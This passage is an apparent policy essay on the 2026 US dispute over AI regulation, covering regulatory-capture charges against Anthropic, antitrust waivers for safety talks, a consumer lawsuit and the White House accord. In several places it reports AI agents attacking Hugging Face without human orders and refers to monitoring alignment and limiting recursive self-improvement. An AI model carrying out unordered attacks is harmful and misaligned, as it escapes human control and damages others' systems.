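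Two days later an Indian newspaper published remarks Vance had made on Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Vance said he did not know Amodei well, but that everybody he knew described him as earnest: "It's not cynical. It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this." He now argued instead that people who believed they were building Frankenstein should stop, and should not ask for a "one-world governance structure" to deal with it (The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*).

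| Official or adviser | Why the executives were asking | Whether the danger was real | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, to reporters | Perhaps as a "Trojan horse" | There are "obviously risks" | Congress and the White House should agree on smart rules |
| Trump, on social media | As part of a "SICK conspiracy", or from bad business judgment | AI takeover is a "HOAX" | No guardrail beyond a strong president |
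| Vance, on *All-In* | Amodei sincerely believes in the danger | Developers may be building "Frankenstein" | Developers should stop, and hand out defensive tools |
| Sacks | As a political ploy, perhaps an orchestrated one | The alarm is manufactured | Companies should slow down by themselves |

Vance's two statements can be reconciled. The first was about the companies in general, while the second passed on other people's opinion of one man. A chief executive can be sincere even if his company gains from what he asks for, as Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers allows. Still, Vance had given up the part of the charge that Sacks pressed hardest in October 2025, that Anthropic was stoking fear as a strategy.

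In its place, Vance argued that companies should not build what they think is too dangerous to build, an argument that does not draw on Stigler. Many safety campaigners say the same to Anthropic, and Coxon had just acted on it. But Vance also complained that companies were desperate for tools to defend themselves against the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest models and could not get them. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Officials had themselves forced the company to withdraw two models in June.

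Trump's "hoax" claim has a similar problem, because in the same burst of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He could mean that criminals might misuse AI but that AI will never escape human control. That view is respectable, but it is narrower than "hoax" suggests, and it does not answer Amodei, whose example was an attack that no human had ordered.

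### Would rules enrich the companies or ruin them?

The capture charge makes sense only if regulation helps the firms that ask for it, but Trump assumed in his question that it would destroy them. If strict rules would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for them would be a very poor way to shut out competitors.

Stigler would have agreed with Trump that industries don't lobby for their own ruin, but he would have concluded that the rules were not ruinous. Trump left out that possibility and the executives' own explanation, that the danger was bad enough to justify the losses. A warning is more believable when the person giving it stands to lose by it, so the more damage Trump predicted for the companies, the more reason he gave to think their leaders are sincere.

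Both men's suspicions could still be right. Trump wrote "if strongly implemented", and perhaps the executives expected a mild version, a Trojan horse of strict-sounding rules that they could meet and newcomers could not. To find out, officials would have had to check whom each requirement in Amodei's proposal covered. None of them did so in the remarks that became public that week.

Trump was also probably wrong about bankruptcy. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on each new model largely because their rivals do. If they all slowed down together, each could keep selling its current model for longer and spend less on replacing it. Shares slipped on 14 September because traders expected less demand for chips and data centre construction, which hurts suppliers but not necessarily developers. A joint slowdown could therefore make the leading companies more profitable even without safety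 rules or captured officials, and this gives Trump's allies a better argument than the ones they used.

One sentence in Amodei's essay fits that reading. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A suspicious reader will take this as a promise that today's leaders will stay ahead. The innocent reading is that no company would join a plan that made it lose its position, so any workable plan has to include an assurance like this.

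Whether a slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage depends on how it works. If one company is a year ahead of another and both must stop improving their models for a year, the leader is still a year ahead afterward. If the limit applies only above a capability level the leader has already reached, the follower can keep working and catch up during that year. Amodei addressed his plan to frontier companies, so it is closer to the second kind, although companies that caught up would then face the same limit.

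Critics on the right made the lock-in argument without addressing this. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) repeated the point about compliance costs and added that large firms can influence common standards more easily than new competitors. It also noted that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears about fake news and spam that now look quaint. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 were predictions, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened.

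The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, made the charge on China's behalf. It accused Amodei of trying to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper thought the slowdown plan was designed to keep China behind, whereas Trump thought only China would be happy about a slowdown.

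### Slowing down without permission

Sacks told the companies that if they were worried about the pace, they should slow down themselves, and that they needed neither an antitrust waiver nor a government approval regime to do it. This argument is useful because it separates the danger from the request for protection. A company can train its next model more slowly on its own, so if it will do so only once the government has restricted its rivals or relaxed the competition laws, people may reasonably ask why.

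A company that slows down alone delays AI progress very little. Suppose the leading developer stops for six months while a rival two months behind carries on. The rival reaches the leader's level after two months, so the world has gained only two months. When the leader starts again, it is four months behind a company that chose not to slow down. Sacks's advice works well if the danger comes mainly from each company's own carelessness, since six months of extra care still makes that company's models safer, but it works badly if the danger comes from whichever company is fastest.

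Anthropic did take some of the advice. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was short, but it was a real setback for a company in a close race.

Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The week before, he and his co-hosts had suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" (a psychological operation) tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Competition from open-source AI is at least a plausible motive, but the sequence of events gives no independent reason to suspect coordination. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would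 have been odd for its managers to arrange for an employee to tell the world that the company was gambling with lives, and for a senior colleague to agree that it had no plan.

If the companies follow Sacks's advice by agreeing with each other to improve their products more slowly, they could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to cut exhaust pollution, and they settled by promising to stop. Section 1 does not forbid one company from slowing down on its own, or companies from asking Congress for a law that makes everyone slow down.

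Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors may not justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei's case for pacing comes close to that argument. A law requiring the slowdown would remove the antitrust problem, and a waiver might, but Sacks opposed both waivers and approval regimes.

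### The antitrust waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he is alarmed when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He argued that they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious when they also ask for the exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

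Ferguson made the most precise version of the capture charge of any official in the dispute. He argued that regulation would keep new firms out, and the exemption would let existing firms stop competing. Together they would create the "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that Andreessen had predicted in 2023. But Ferguson did not discuss how narrow the exemption was. It would cover conversations about safety, which is much less than permission to agree on the speed of development.

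People outside the government had similar worries. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation, and objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a stake because Cohere competes with those companies, but it is also the kind of firm that people who make the capture charge say they are protecting, and few other such firms had spoken up. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers shared the concern.

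The companies accused of forming a cartel disagreed on whether they needed the waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the same day that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for one. The talks seem to have been about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The three were also working on an industry standards body, and Altman told employees they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks for*).

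Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Warning each other about an attack carries little risk, and the antitrust authorities had already published a statement allowing companies to share cybersecurity information. Agreeing on a common test for dangerous capabilities is somewhat riskier, since the test might favor the companies that wrote it, and agreeing to hold back products is the riskiest.

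Congress was already considering protection for the safest of these. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so the idea predates Amodei's essay. The exemption would not have covered an agreement on the pace of AI development.

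By October the administration had moved from suspicion to rejection, calling the exemption bid "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Investors use "moat" for whatever keeps competitors away from a business. Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

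On the same day, 7 October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, a magazine usually critical of Trump. They still took the danger seriously, and proposed a way to structure safety talks until what they considered real leadership arrived in Washington. Few people in the administration both distrusted the companies' motives and took the risk seriously.

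Some antitrust experts thought the waiver was unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggested, and described several routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust* (2026)). It raised the possibility of clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies, which would be easy for the administration to give and would not oblige Ferguson to excuse anything that harmed smaller firms.

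### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, still often called xAI) in the federal court for northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to slow how fast they improve competing products. They want to represent other subscribers and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses.

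Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the evidence is unusual. Antitrust plaintiffs usually hope to find incriminating emails, but these four relied on press reports and the executives' public statements. They wrote that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treated Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They used Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

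The plaintiffs did not claim that the safety concerns were fake, and they don't need to. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an agreement can be illegal even if the people who made it sincerely fear for the public.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to show that there was an agreement. Publicly agreeing with an essay is not obviously a contract, and Musk had said that research would probably not slow. They also have to show that they lost something, and it is difficult to put a price on improvements a chatbot might have received. The companies can also argue that much of what they said was addressed to the government, and courts generally protect businesses that petition for a law, even one that would hurt competitors.

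Whatever its merits, the suit bears on Sacks's advice because it gave companies a concrete reason to stop talking to each other about coordinating a slowdown, which they would have to do to make it effective. Companies that slowed down separately would have had little to fear from the suit.

### The White House meeting of 29 September

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch on 29 September. Vance attended, along with the treasury secretary, the Speaker of the House, the heads of Microsoft, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Earlier that day Trump had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to The Journal's *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree to*. He also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

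The result was a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it along with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four things each company promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats
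- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They face no penalty for breaking the promises, and the text does not specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

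Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord partly adopted Amodei's first step, since an outside auditor resembles an embedded evaluator with less access. It included no limit on pace, no waiver and no rule for companies that did not sign.

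The capture charge could also be made against the accord. Six large incumbents agreed, with the president's approval, to meet and write the industry's standards, and no start-up signed. The promises are voluntary, so they do not keep anyone out of the market now. But if Congress later made them law, newcomers would have to meet standards written by the companies they hoped to displace. Gomez made the same complaint about the waiver. The accord also did not protect the signatories from antitrust suits, since a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a statement.

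Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks. Many of the administration's critics felt that talk of hoaxes and hidden motives had become a way to avoid discussing those risks. That complaint is strongest against Trump and Sacks. Amodei's reasons for writing his essay don't affect whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and explaining the attack would have answered him better than speculating about his motives. The complaint is less fair to Vance, who admitted the danger and argued about who should deal with it.

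Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a limited version of what Vance had mocked. Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote to his next essay.

### Amodei's second proposal

Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. By then Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider duty to pace the frontier. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block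 a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

Amodei's outline is much closer to what the capture charge describes than anything Anthropic had backed in 2025. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for permission, but under the outline an official could order a developer to stop work. As with any licence, this would be hardest on small companies. Amodei tried to limit officials' discretion by requiring a defined administrative procedure, which the administration's informal vetting of models lacked.

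Right-wing critics asked who would benefit from regulation. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) raised the question in its subtitle, and HotAir repeated a joke that Amodei's essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". More substantially, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the organisations able to test frontier models belong to a small network of people connected to Anthropic's founders by money, friendship and careers, so "government regulation" would in practice put Anthropic's associates in charge of its rivals.

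HotAir overstated the ties when it described those organisations as directly controlled by Anthropic or people close to it, but the ties exist and the field is small. A law could reduce the problem by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, and by barring anyone with a financial stake in a developer from testing its competitors. The same objection applies more strongly to the White House accord, which has no rule about who may choose the auditor.
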